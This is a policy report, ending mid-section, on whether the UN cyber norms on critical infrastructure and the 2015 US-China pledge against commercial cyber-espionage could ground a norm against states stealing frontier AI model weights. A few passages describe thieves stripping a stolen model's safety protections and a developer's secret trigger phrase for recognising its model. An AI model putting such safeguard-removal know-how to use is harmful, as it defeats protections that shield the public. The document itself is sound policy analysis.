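# Can the UN cyber norms on critical infrastructure guide norms against state theft of AI model weights?

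## The UN cyber norms, AI model weights and what attribution means

The UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary rules for how states use computers and networks. Government experts agreed on them at the United Nations in 2015. One norm is that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that provide essential services to the public, such as power grids and hospitals. The experts did not write the norms with AI in mind, and none of them mentions it.

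The 2015 UN cyber norms bear on AI now because of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model without its developer, so the weights of the most capable models, called frontier models, are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Like the 2015 norms, a norm against stealing weights would be a shared expectation about state behaviour, would probably be voluntary, and would cover acts that the victim may never notice or may be unable to attribute to a government.

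### How the norms came about

States negotiated the norms in a series of UN Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small committees of officials from selected states that can publish only what all their members accept. GGEs produced reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and the 2015 report contained the eleven norms. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 70/237 by consensus, calling on all member states to be guided by that report in their use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and what runs on them).

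The 2015 wording was brief. Experts from 25 states, including China, Russia and the United States, met between December 2019 and May 2021 to add an "additional layer of understanding", writing several paragraphs on each norm about what a state would do to follow it. The resulting United Nations *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) remains the best guide to what the states that negotiated the norms took them to mean.

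A GGE speaks only for the states that sit on it. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), a parallel UN forum that any member state could join, reaffirmed the norms, so the whole UN membership has now endorsed them. The OEWG ended in July 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, succeeded it. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, a reference page on internet policy, lists carrying out the agreed norms among the new forum's subjects.

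### The eleven norms

The numbering follows paragraph 13 of the 2015 report. In plain words:

- 13(a): States should cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices.
- 13(b): After an incident, states should consider all relevant information, including the larger context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences.
- 13(c): States should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICTs.
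- 13(d): States should consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICTs.
- 13(e): States should respect UN resolutions on human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.
- 13(f): No state should carry out, or knowingly back, an ICT operation that breaches its duties under international law and that deliberately damages critical infrastructure or impairs the services such infrastructure gives the public.
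- 13(g): States should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure from ICT threats.
- 13(h): States should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory.
- 13(i): States should take reasonable steps to keep the ICT supply chain sound, and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
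- 13(j): States should encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and should share the remedies.
- 13(k): A state should not harm the systems of another state's authorized computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

Four of these norms matter most for model weights, and the experts explained them in more detail in 2021. For norm 13(b), they listed what a victim state should consider before drawing a conclusion: the incident's technical attributes, its scope, scale and impact, its bearing on international peace, and the results of talks with the other states concerned. They set no standard of proof and named no body to judge the evidence, though they suggested that the UN might later work towards common understandings on attribution.

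Norm 13(c) applies once a state knows of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or receives notice of one in good faith. The state should then take feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem. The experts did not expect any state to monitor everything on its networks, and a state that lacks the means to act may ask others for help. In the procedure they described, the victim notifies the state from which the activity comes, and that state acknowledges receipt without committing itself to agreeing with the complaint.

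People who speak of a norm on critical infrastructure usually mean norm 13(f). Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, though the experts gave examples such as health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections. They were concerned about the loss of services on which a population depends, with effects that can cascade across borders and possibly lead to conflict. The norm covers activity that "damages" or "impairs" critical infrastructure. A spy who copies a file and leaves the system running does neither, at least on a plain reading.

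Under norm 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Each state determines the technical, legal and organisational measures needed to protect it and restore it after an incident. Where a state hosts infrastructure that also serves other countries, the experts suggested cross-border cooperation with the owners and operators to strengthen its security.

These four norms also illustrate a division across the whole list between restraint norms, which set out what states should not do, and protective norms, which set out what they should do. Norms 13(f) and 13(k) are clearly restraint norms, while 13(g), 13(h) and 13(j) are protective. Norm 13(c) does not fit neatly into either group because it is worded as a prohibition but, as the experts explained it, consists mostly of a duty to investigate and act.

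Espionage does not appear in the text of any of the eleven norms. Digital Watch says the norms include refraining from cyber espionage, which goes further than their wording supports. The experts came closest in their notes on 13(i), where they suggested that states might prohibit the exploitation of vulnerabilities that compromise the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems. Stealing weights violates confidentiality. But the suggestion is on a list of national measures that states "can consider", in a passage about product security, and it would be a stretch to read it as a promise not to spy.

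### What "voluntary and non-binding" means

The UN experts wrote in 2021 that norms "reflect the expectations of the international community" and set standards for responsible behaviour. Norms exist alongside international law and do not seek to "limit or prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international ...". A state therefore does not breach a legal duty merely by ignoring a norm. Other states can criticise it for doing so, but they cannot claim legal redress based on the norm.

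Some of the norms still depend on existing law. Norm 13(c) concerns "internationally wrongful acts", and 13(f) concerns activity contrary to a state's legal obligations. Read strictly, 13(f) therefore covers nothing that was lawful before 2015, though it adds a specific political commitment that other governments can quote. States have never agreed on a general legal ban on peacetime spying, so a norm on model weights that borrowed the wording of 13(f) would cover theft only where another legal rule already forbade it.

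The experts repeated the 2015 group's observation that states could add norms to the list over time, and noted separately that binding obligations might follow "if appropriate". Some states still think that carrying out the existing framework is enough, while others want new norms or a binding instrument.

### Model weights and the reasons to steal them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves and capture what it has learned. Training is expensive, but it produces a set of files that can be stolen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, quotes RAND Corporation researchers' judgement that in some cases, though not all, an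 attacker with the weights could use the full model at "a tiny fraction" of what it cost to train.

The developer would also be unable to control or recall the copy. Someone who tricks a model with clever prompts may get unsafe behaviour for a while, but the developer still runs the model and can fix the weakness. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an attacker who has the weights can make a fully unconstrained copy, and a rival country could wipe out what might be years of technological advantage. Similarly, when developers publish weights on purpose, the release is irreversible and bad actors can retrain the model to remove its safety protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

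In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee finds two motives for state theft more convincing than the others. A state might strip out a model's safeguards and misuse it, for instance in surveillance or weapons development. It might also want early possession of a model that the developer uses internally and has not released, particularly one that speeds up AI research, which a lagging country could use to catch up. Banerjee doubts that a state would earn money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it would lack the developer's computing power and economies of scale. A sale to another government might bring $100 million or more, but the price falls if freely available models are only a few months behind. The weights alone would not teach a thief much about how the developer built the model, because they show its architecture but not most of the valuable methods.

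Both uses are private, and Banerjee argues that a state has reason to keep them private because the original developer could recognise the model if the thief offered it to the public. For example, the developer could type in a secret phrase that it had trained the model to answer in a particular way.

### Distillation, and the record of thefts so far

News coverage often confuses distillation with the theft of model weights. In distillation, the copier sends a model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as capturing outputs and reasoning in order to train a different model. The copier has to pay for the training and ends up with new weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities. The copier doesn't need to break into the developer's systems,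 but the questions pass through the developer's own service, where they can leave a record. Someone who steals weights gets the original model, including unreleased versions, and wants to leave no record.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that the officials described this as copying the American labs' intellectual property. The accusation is serious, but it concerns companies and model outputs, so it adds no documented case of weight theft.

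That record is nearly empty. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is that of Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and customises models for other businesses, which suffered two breaches in October 2026. On 9 November the company disclosed that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the same notice, specifies that the intruders reached unfinished model weights. It adds that the company's first notice, a month earlier, had reported no sign of a leak of model data.

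Intruders probably gained access to model weights in 2026, but accounts of the notice differ on whether they also stole them. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's own weights, by a state or anyone else.

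The empty record is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and one that does may keep quiet. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is too low to stop state hackers reliably. Anthropic disputes this assessment, but if it is right, strong defences cannot explain the empty record.

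### Attribution in three steps

Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and whether a state is responsible for it. Someone must first notice the operation, and although a blackout is certain to be noticed, model weights can be copied without anyone noticing. Attribution then takes three steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

The first is to find the servers, accounts and network routes the intruders used. In the second Fireworks breach, the company found that the intruders had entered through an outside cloud provider. Such evidence proves little on its own, because attackers rent or hijack computers in other countries. The experts of 2021 cautioned that the origin of an activity in a state's territory "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

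The second step is to identify the people who carried out the breach. Investigators got this far with the first Fireworks breach, which they traced to a known criminal group. The company has not publicly said who was responsible for the second.

The third step is to connect those people to a government, and it can fail even when the thief is known. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stood trial in San Francisco for stealing the company's AI trade secrets to assist two Chinese companies. *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdict but threw out the economic espionage convictions, for lack of evidence that Ding knew of or intended a benefit to the Chinese government. A criminal court requires more proof than a foreign ministry does before naming a culprit,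 but this court could not tie the theft to a state even though it knew who had taken the files.

The requirements of the third step also depend on the accusation. A government may carry out an operation itself, direct it, support it, or tolerate it. Norm 13(f) covers a state that conducts an attack or knowingly supports one, while 13(c) extends to a state that knowingly lets others use its territory. Evidence that officials knowingly tolerated an operation might support a complaint under 13(c) but fall well short of what 13(f) requires.

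A state can observe a norm against stealing other countries' model weights even if none of these steps is taken and nobody can trace a theft. But its rivals cannot distinguish its restraint from an undetected theft, and they can hold it to the norm only if they know who carried out a theft.

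## The case for extending the critical infrastructure norms to model weights

A government that wants to discourage other states from stealing its companies' model weights could start with the 2015 UN norms, which all UN member states have endorsed. These norms let each state decide what counts as its critical infrastructure and do not depend on a particular technology, and the states that developed them expected to add more norms. A norm may also influence governments that nobody has caught, which matters if a theft leaves no trace. This argument is an inference from UN documents and research on how norms form, not a summary of any government's proposal. Its main difficulty is that norm 13(f) is about damaging infrastructure, while stealing weights only requires copying them.

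### What the UN texts leave open

The 2021 United Nations report's examples of critical infrastructure are not a closed list, and the experts said that leaving a sector out did not condone attacks on it. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), all UN members reaffirmed each state's right to designate its own critical infrastructure. They also expressed concern that data centres and cloud computing services are increasingly vulnerable and saw a need to secure AI systems and training data, but that passage does not mention model weights.

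A government could add its frontier AI developers to its list of critical infrastructure without anyone's approval. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That does not cover developers themselves, since a company may keep its weights in a designated data centre while its offices, staff and research network stay outside the category.

Designation has limits as a diplomatic tool. The experts suggested that states might share what they classify as critical, but no state has to publish its list, and a foreign agency can hardly respect a designation it doesn't know about. Governments could also overuse designation. Much of the norm's moral force comes from protecting hospitals and power stations, and a government that designates every valuable company will weaken it.

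The evidence that the norms are technology-neutral is slightly weaker than supporters of that claim might like. The phrase comes from a chair's summary attached to the United Nations report on the first OEWG, which finished in 2021, and the summary is not part of the text that states adopted by consensus. In the adopted text, states concluded that their concern was the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves. That is still enough to answer the objection that the norms cannot apply to an AI laboratory because diplomats in 2015 had power grids in mind.

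James A. Lewis, a long-time writer on cyber diplomacy, argues in *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the eleven norms do not address AI or cloud computing and need a "refresh". He can be right even if the norms are neutral about technology. A ban on damaging infrastructure applies whatever software the infrastructure runs, but that neutrality does not extend the list of acts that states should avoid.

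States can still extend that list, and in 2025 they concluded they could do so while carrying out the existing norms. The Global Mechanism has taken over both tasks.

### Norm 13(f), clause by clause

Suppose an intelligence agency breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights of a frontier model without disturbing anything. Suppose also that the developer's government has publicly designated the company as critical infrastructure, so nobody disputes its status.

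Norm 13(f) covers states that "conduct or knowingly support" an operation. This includes a break-in by a state agency, or by a criminal gang that the agency paid or equipped to do it. It is less clear whether the norm covers a government that buys the weights from criminals afterwards, because that government had no part in the theft. A standing offer to buy stolen weights might count as support, but a one-off opportunistic purchase probably would not.

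The operation must also breach the state's obligations under international law, and a government accused of copying weights would surely argue that peacetime spying does not breach them.

Even if the victim wins that argument, the copying must also have damaged something. Computer scientists distinguish between a loss of confidentiality, when an outsider reads private data; a loss of integrity, when an outsider alters data or how a system works; and a loss of availability, when users cannot get in. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, reserve the word "cyberattack" for operations that do more than access data. One of their examples is Shamoon, a virus that struck the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. It sent files to an unknown outside server and then wholly or partly wiped about 35,000 computers. Domestic oil distribution stopped for seventeen days.

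If a state had carried out the Shamoon attack on Saudi Aramco after 2015, wiping the company's computers would clearly have fallen under norm 13(f). If the intruders had only taken files, which would be similar to a theft of model weights, Saudi Aramco would have lost secrets but kept its computers and its deliveries, and the norm would not have applied.

Someone who favours a broad reading could reply that the theft damages the developer, because a rival now holds what the developer spent heavily to make. The UN experts did mention harm to a country's economy and national security in 2021, but they described it as a result of damaging or impairing infrastructure, and secretly copying the weights leaves the infrastructure working as well as before.

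The norm also covers acts that impair the "use and operation" of infrastructure, but copying a model's weights does not do this, because the model continues to answer its users. If the norm also counted interruptions caused by the developer shutting down its service to look for the intruder, whether a state had breached it would depend on whether the developer noticed the theft.

A better argument for the broad reading is that a government could reasonably treat a hidden foreign presence in a frontier laboratory as possible preparation for sabotage. Finnemore and Hollis point out that the same access lets an intruder read a system or wreck it, so a victim who finds foreign code may not know which its author intended. They cite a 2015 estimate that intruders spent an average of 205 days inside a victim's system before anyone detected them. But norm 13(f) does not cover preparation for sabotage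 either. Lewis's RUSI commentary suggests a new norm against placing malware on other countries' infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption, which would hardly be necessary if the present wording covered it.

The norm's closing words refer to providing "services to the public". A company whose model hospitals or banks use every day can fairly claim to provide such a service. An unreleased model that only the developer's researchers use does not serve the public, yet Banerjee's analysis of motives suggests that it is among the models a state would most want. The phrase might apply only to impairment, in which case the norm would cover any intentional damage to critical infrastructure. But the word "otherwise" links damage to impairment, which suggests that the drafters thought of damage as one way to interrupt a service.

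The same test gives a different result for sabotage, as the table shows. Each operation in the table is assumed to have been carried out by a foreign state, against a designated target, and in breach of international law.

| Operation | Damage or impairment | Service to the public | Within norm 13(f)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies weights and leaves | None | Continues | No |
| Copies weights, then wipes servers to hide its tracks | Yes | Depends on what the servers did | Perhaps, for the wiping only |
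| Corrupts the training of an unreleased model | Yes | None yet | Doubtful |
| Shuts down a data centre on which hospitals rely | Yes | Stops | Yes |

The diplomatic record supports the narrow reading. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, collects proposals that states made in the second OEWG between 2021 and 2025. In 2021, China proposed that states oppose activities that impair other states' critical infrastructure or "steal important data" from it, but the proposal did not win consensus. Kastelic left out proposals that only restated existing norms, so he evidently regarded China's text as going further than 13(f).

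### What a norm against copying would have to state

States could avoid these problems with a norm that specifically names the copying of model weights. Under one possible wording, a state should not copy a frontier model's weights without the developer's permission, knowingly support such copying, or knowingly acquire or use weights that someone else has copied in this way. The norm would explicitly apply whether or not the copying damages a system or interrupts a service.

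Because the norm would cover both acquiring and using weights, it would apply to a government that buys them from criminals. Its wording on permission would exclude weights that developers choose to publish. The norm would also not cover distillation.

Drafters would have to define "frontier model", and in doing so they would face a trade-off that Finnemore and Hollis describe between rules and standards. A rule specifies the expected behaviour in advance. For instance, it might protect every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Officials could apply such a rule easily, but it would soon be out of date. A standard, such as protection for "the most capable models", would last longer, but an accused government could argue afterwards about whether it applied. Protecting all unpublished weights would remove the problem of definition, but states would have to agree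 not to copy even an adversary's military models, and few defence ministries would accept that.

The drafters would also have to decide whether to keep the reference to international law in 13(f). Keeping it would bring the dispute over whether spying is lawful into the norm. Without it, states that accepted the norm would be giving up something that many consider themselves entitled to do, which is hard to reconcile with the repeated UN statement that norms do not seek to prohibit lawful action. Governments can still use a voluntary norm to treat lawful conduct as irresponsible, but they would have to agree on that openly, and Lewis says that UN cyber negotiations routinely exclude espionage.

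### The AI norms that states proposed in the OEWG

Governments have already tried to add norms on AI. Before the second OEWG's seventh session, in 2024, the chair invited states to suggest specific new norms. South Africa proposed one against AI-powered cyber operations and "attacks on AI systems". The proposed norm would presumably cover corrupting a model. It might also cover copying one, depending on what counts as an attack, but the short text Kastelic quotes does not define the term.

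Bangladesh proposed that states ensure the AI technologies in their ICT systems are transparent, accountable and unbiased, which concerns how the systems behave rather than their theft. It also proposed that states refrain from unauthorised access to data stored in another state's jurisdiction. Taken literally, this would protect model weights, but it would also protect nearly every other file on a foreign server, amounting to a general ban on cyber-espionage. None of the proposals in Kastelic's list, which is not exhaustive, mentions weights.

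No proposed norm on any subject won consensus, so the failure of the AI proposals is weak evidence of what states think of AI. Kastelic describes an ongoing dispute over whether to write new norms at all. Most states that spoke on the subject in 2023 held that the existing norms were sufficient and that the task was to implement them. A smaller group wanted new norms or a binding treaty. Russia and Cuba argued that voluntary norms were ineffective, while Iran and Cuba objected that too few states had taken part in writing the 2015 list. Since the OEWG worked by consensus, either side could block the other.

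States agreed in 2022 that both kinds of work could proceed together, but their statements on the final report in July 2025 showed that their positions had barely changed. The United Nations report records only that states were still discussing several proposals for new norms.

A norm on weights therefore has no obvious sponsor. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but it was among the states that wanted to concentrate on the existing norms. If it proposed a new one, it would depart from that position and strengthen its opponents' case that the 2015 list is incomplete. Lewis thinks there is now no space for any new UN agreement on norms, though he thinks states should begin discussing difficult norms, including ones on espionage.

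A more modest route would be to expand the explanations that the experts attached to the norms in 2021. Australia and the United States, among others, favoured doing this for the three critical infrastructure norms, 13(f), 13(g) and 13(h). The expanded explanations could name AI developers as an example of infrastructure that a state may wish to designate and protect, but they could not plausibly reinterpret "damages" to include copying.

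### What a norm does besides justify punishment

Even if states adopted a sentence on model weights, they would not yet have a norm as political scientists use the term. The standard definition is "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". By this definition, nobody can create a norm simply by announcing it, because some group has to share the belief about what behavior is proper (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

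Finnemore and Hollis identify four ingredients in the definition of a norm, and a norm on model weights would require a choice about each. Identity is the group the norm applies to, which might be all UN members or only the few states able to steal from a well-defended laboratory. Behaviour is the act the norm requires or forbids. Propriety is the basis for judging the act right or wrong, such as law, a political agreement or professional culture. The fourth is the collective expectation itself, the only ingredient that a UN vote cannot supply.

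The members of a group can support the same norm for different reasons. Finnemore and Hollis call this an "incompletely theorized" agreement, an idea they borrow from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. For example, software companies support the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities because it protects their profits, while governments support it for national security. Countries could likewise support a norm against weight theft for different reasons. A country with leading AI companies might want to preserve its advantage, while a country with none might fear that a thief would strip out a model's safeguards.

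Some norms grow from habit, when repeated behavior that nobody challenges comes to be expected. Finnemore and Hollis give the example of people at a week-long meeting who sit down at random on the first day and by the end of the week speak of "Jane's seat". They interpret the US indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies as an attempt to stop state spying for commercial advantage from becoming normal in this way. China rejected the charges and pointed to US spying on Huawei.

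The same could happen with weights. If governments discover thefts and keep quiet, other states may conclude that the practice is common and tolerated. A public norm would give governments a reason to object, and they could condemn a theft even when they could not name the culprit. This would be weaker than an indictment, but it would show other states that such theft is not accepted.

Most norms that matter for regulation need deliberate promotion by what scholars call norm entrepreneurs, who describe a problem in a way that suggests who should do what about it. In the 1990s, for example, campaigners persuaded governments to see landmines as indiscriminate killers of civilians rather than ordinary defensive equipment. Such descriptions are hard to dislodge, so whoever describes a problem first has an advantage. Model weights could be described as critical infrastructure, as trade secrets,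 or as something closer to a dangerous weapon that should not spread. The infrastructure description comes with an agreed UN text and a permanent forum, but also with the idea that the wrong lies in damaging something, which does not fit theft.

Finnemore and Hollis identify three tools for promoting a norm: incentives, persuasion and socialisation, the process by which members of a group learn to act as the group expects. Punishment is only one kind of incentive. In 2021 the UN experts encouraged states to put their own operations affecting foreign critical infrastructure under "comprehensive review and oversight", which hints at how tools other than punishment might work. If an intelligence service's lawyers had to check a planned theft of weights against a published commitment, some operations might not be approved. This restraint would not depend on victims detecting anything, but it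 would require the government to take its own commitment at least somewhat seriously.

Finnemore and Hollis think even an insincere promise can matter. The Soviet Union did not mean the human rights commitments it made in the 1975 Helsinki Accords, but campaigners used them to put pressure on Soviet practices. The comparison to model theft is limited because those campaigners could name imprisoned dissidents, while nobody can point to a theft that goes undetected. Finnemore and Hollis also acknowledge that failure may be the most common outcome for new cyber norms.

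### How the European Union turned norms into law

*A UN Effect* (Pawlak 2026), a study for the think tank Interface, identified 55 measures within the European Union that put the UN cyber norms into practice. Critical infrastructure protection was among the areas where EU measures matched the norms best. Implementation looked strongest where a law defined duties and gave an authority the power to oversee them.

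The EU does not present most of these measures as contributions to the UN framework. Pawlak counted a measure if it served the aims of a norm, whatever the reason for its adoption. The study can therefore show that EU law and the UN norms agree, but not that the norms caused the laws. The EU had its own reasons to want secure hospitals and power grids, and might have passed much the same legislation without the 2015 norms.

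Pawlak also found that the EU had implemented norms that require action more readily than norms that require restraint. As Pawlak acknowledges, part of the difference may arise because a new security regulation is easy for researchers to find, while an operation that an agency decided against leaves little public record. The study also covers only EU-level measures, and member states keep control of foreign and security policy, so any restraint by European intelligence services would mostly fall outside its scope.

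The EU's experience suggests that norm 13(g), on protecting one's own infrastructure, is more promising for model weights than 13(f). A government can use domestic law to designate a developer, appoint an inspector and require the developer to guard its weights, without new UN wording or a promise from any rival.

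## The case for a ban on commercial cyber-espionage as the better precedent

Norm 13(f) forbids damage, but copying model weights damages nothing. One response is to treat the theft as spying rather than as an attack, because states have at least once agreed to limit spying. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for the benefit of its own firms, and the G20 adopted nearly the same words two months later. The promise applies even when nothing is damaged, has the backing of the two leading AI powers, and coincided with a large fall in reported Chinese intrusions. But it covers only theft for commercial gain, and a government may want weights for its armed forces.

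### Peacetime spying in international law

When the pledge was made, international law did not seriously restrict espionage or distinguish between stealing state secrets and stealing commercial ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*. Lawyers had looked for restrictions in the ban on intervening in other states' affairs and in World Trade Organization agreements, but their arguments did not change what states did.

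States that spy have a reason to leave the law this way, since a ban would bind their own agencies. In 2015, for example, intruders copied the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and US officials suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of" saluted the intruders, as Segal recounts in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. A US official who called the operation unlawful would have been condemning work that American agencies also do.

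The United States instead distinguished between kinds of spying by their purpose. It accepted spying for national security but objected to spying that gave a country's companies an advantage. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) reports that before the 2015 summit, US intelligence agencies declared that they collected nothing to benefit American firms, while China gave no such assurance. Few governments had supported the American distinction. Edward Snowden's leaks, which began in June 2013, made it harder to defend because they showed US agencies spying on foreign companies to inform trade negotiations.

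### Whether an intrusion breaches sovereignty

Another legal argument concerns the break-in rather than what the intruder takes. States agree that sovereignty matters online. *International law*, a chapter by Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) in a UNIDIR volume, recounts that the 2015 UN experts listed sovereign equality among the principles that apply to state use of ICTs. But states disagree about whether sovereignty is also a rule that a cyber operation can break without breaking any other.

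*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how states disagree about when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to another's systems is a violation. Most Western states follow the Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber law by legal experts, and require physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with inherently governmental work. The United Kingdom does not accept that a rule against violating sovereignty exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

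Only the French and African position clearly makes copying weights unlawful. On the Tallinn view, copying is not a violation because the model continues to work. The British rely on the ban on intervention, which doesn't cover copying either, because the theft of a file does not compel a government to change any policy.

This affects how a victim may respond. A state that has suffered an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise be unlawful. Without an unlawful act, it is mostly limited to measures that are always open to it, such as imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats.

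Kurosaki thinks "AI sovereignty" may shift the balance. The term refers to a state's capacity to develop and control AI, including model weights, without foreign dependence or manipulation. States that kept the law loose to protect their own spying now have assets that it fails to protect. In 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first US export control on advanced model weights, which the government rescinded that May, and a June 2026 executive order told agencies to prioritise defending AI systems as critical infrastructure. Austria's 2024 position paper had already extended the sovereignty rule to industrial cyber-espionage. Kurosaki asks why, if breaking into a chipmaker violates sovereignty, breaking into an AI training system would be different.

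This describes the American dilemma well but is weaker as a forecast. Kurosaki expects customary law, which grows from what states do and accept as law, to move towards the strict position. China and Russia are often accused of violating the sovereignty they champion, but this need not prevent the shift. As the International Court of Justice explained in its Nicaragua judgment, a rule survives breaches that the offender denies, but weakens when states claim a right to break it. Clapper's remark is awkward for this argument because it came from the victim's side. Washington has also opposed a dedicated group on international law in the Global Mechanism. Valuable AI models give states more reason both to protect their own laboratories and to spy on those of other states.

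If the strict position prevailed, copying weights would meet norm 13(f)'s requirement of a breach of international law, but it would still not count as damage.

### The September 2015 pledge

Obama and Xi avoided the legal question by making a political promise. The United States had built up pressure for more than a year. It indicted the five Chinese officers in May 2014, and on 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of people responsible for serious cyber operations, including the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. By late August the press was reporting that the United States was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015). Xi said in Seattle a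 few days later that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form". By mid-October the Treasury had not used the order against anyone.

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit, dated 25 September, records the promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

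China published the same commitment in its Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The list's passage on technology and trade adds that states should not misappropriate intellectual property for their companies' advantage. That clause is not limited to cyber means, so it would also cover an employee recruited to carry files out of the building.

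Alongside the promise, the two governments agreed to answer requests for information about malicious cyber activity in good time and to cooperate with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side was responding, with a hotline for disputes, and a separate group of senior experts would discuss norms. At the first ministerial meeting, in December 2015, officials agreed guidelines for requesting help and planned joint exercises. These arrangements gave a victim somewhere to take a complaint, but the review covered only replies to requests, and nobody was assigned to check whether either state was still stealing.

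The United Kingdom soon made a similar agreement with China, and Australia did the same in 2017. In November 2015, G20 leaders in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Poplin (2015), in *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué*, reads the paragraph as leaving room for ordinary intelligence work. Obama said that the United States had drafted the norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The G20 text omits the word "knowingly", which was in the Obama-Xi pledge, and so is slightly stricter about support. But it states what countries should do, whereas Obama and Xi had said what their governments would do.

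### The fall in Chinese intrusions

The most detailed early evidence on compliance comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It drew on its own investigations and its monitoring of customers, and counted a compromise whenever one of these groups entered a victim's network remotely. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

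The decline was steep, from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FireEye figures reported in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). These figures appear to include every compromise active in the month, so a long one would be counted more than once. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. From September 2015 to June 2016, it saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

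Some of the remaining intrusions looked like the commercial espionage that Xi had renounced. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four firms connected with semiconductor manufacturing, although FireEye saw no data leave. Another group gathered files on navigation software at a US technology company and seemed to be preparing to steal them.

FireEye's count shows a decline in hacking, but it doesn't measure compliance. It includes government victims and doesn't separate commercial theft from other spying. It also covers only what FireEye could see. Still, FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it has little reason to invent a decline.

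### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye dates the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, by a FireEye writer in The Cipher Brief, reports more than 60 Chinese operations against US targets in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement, and a handful afterwards. On those numbers, well over half of the fall came before the presidents met. The article concludes that the agreement "locked in" an existing trend, and that China gave up operations it no longer wanted.

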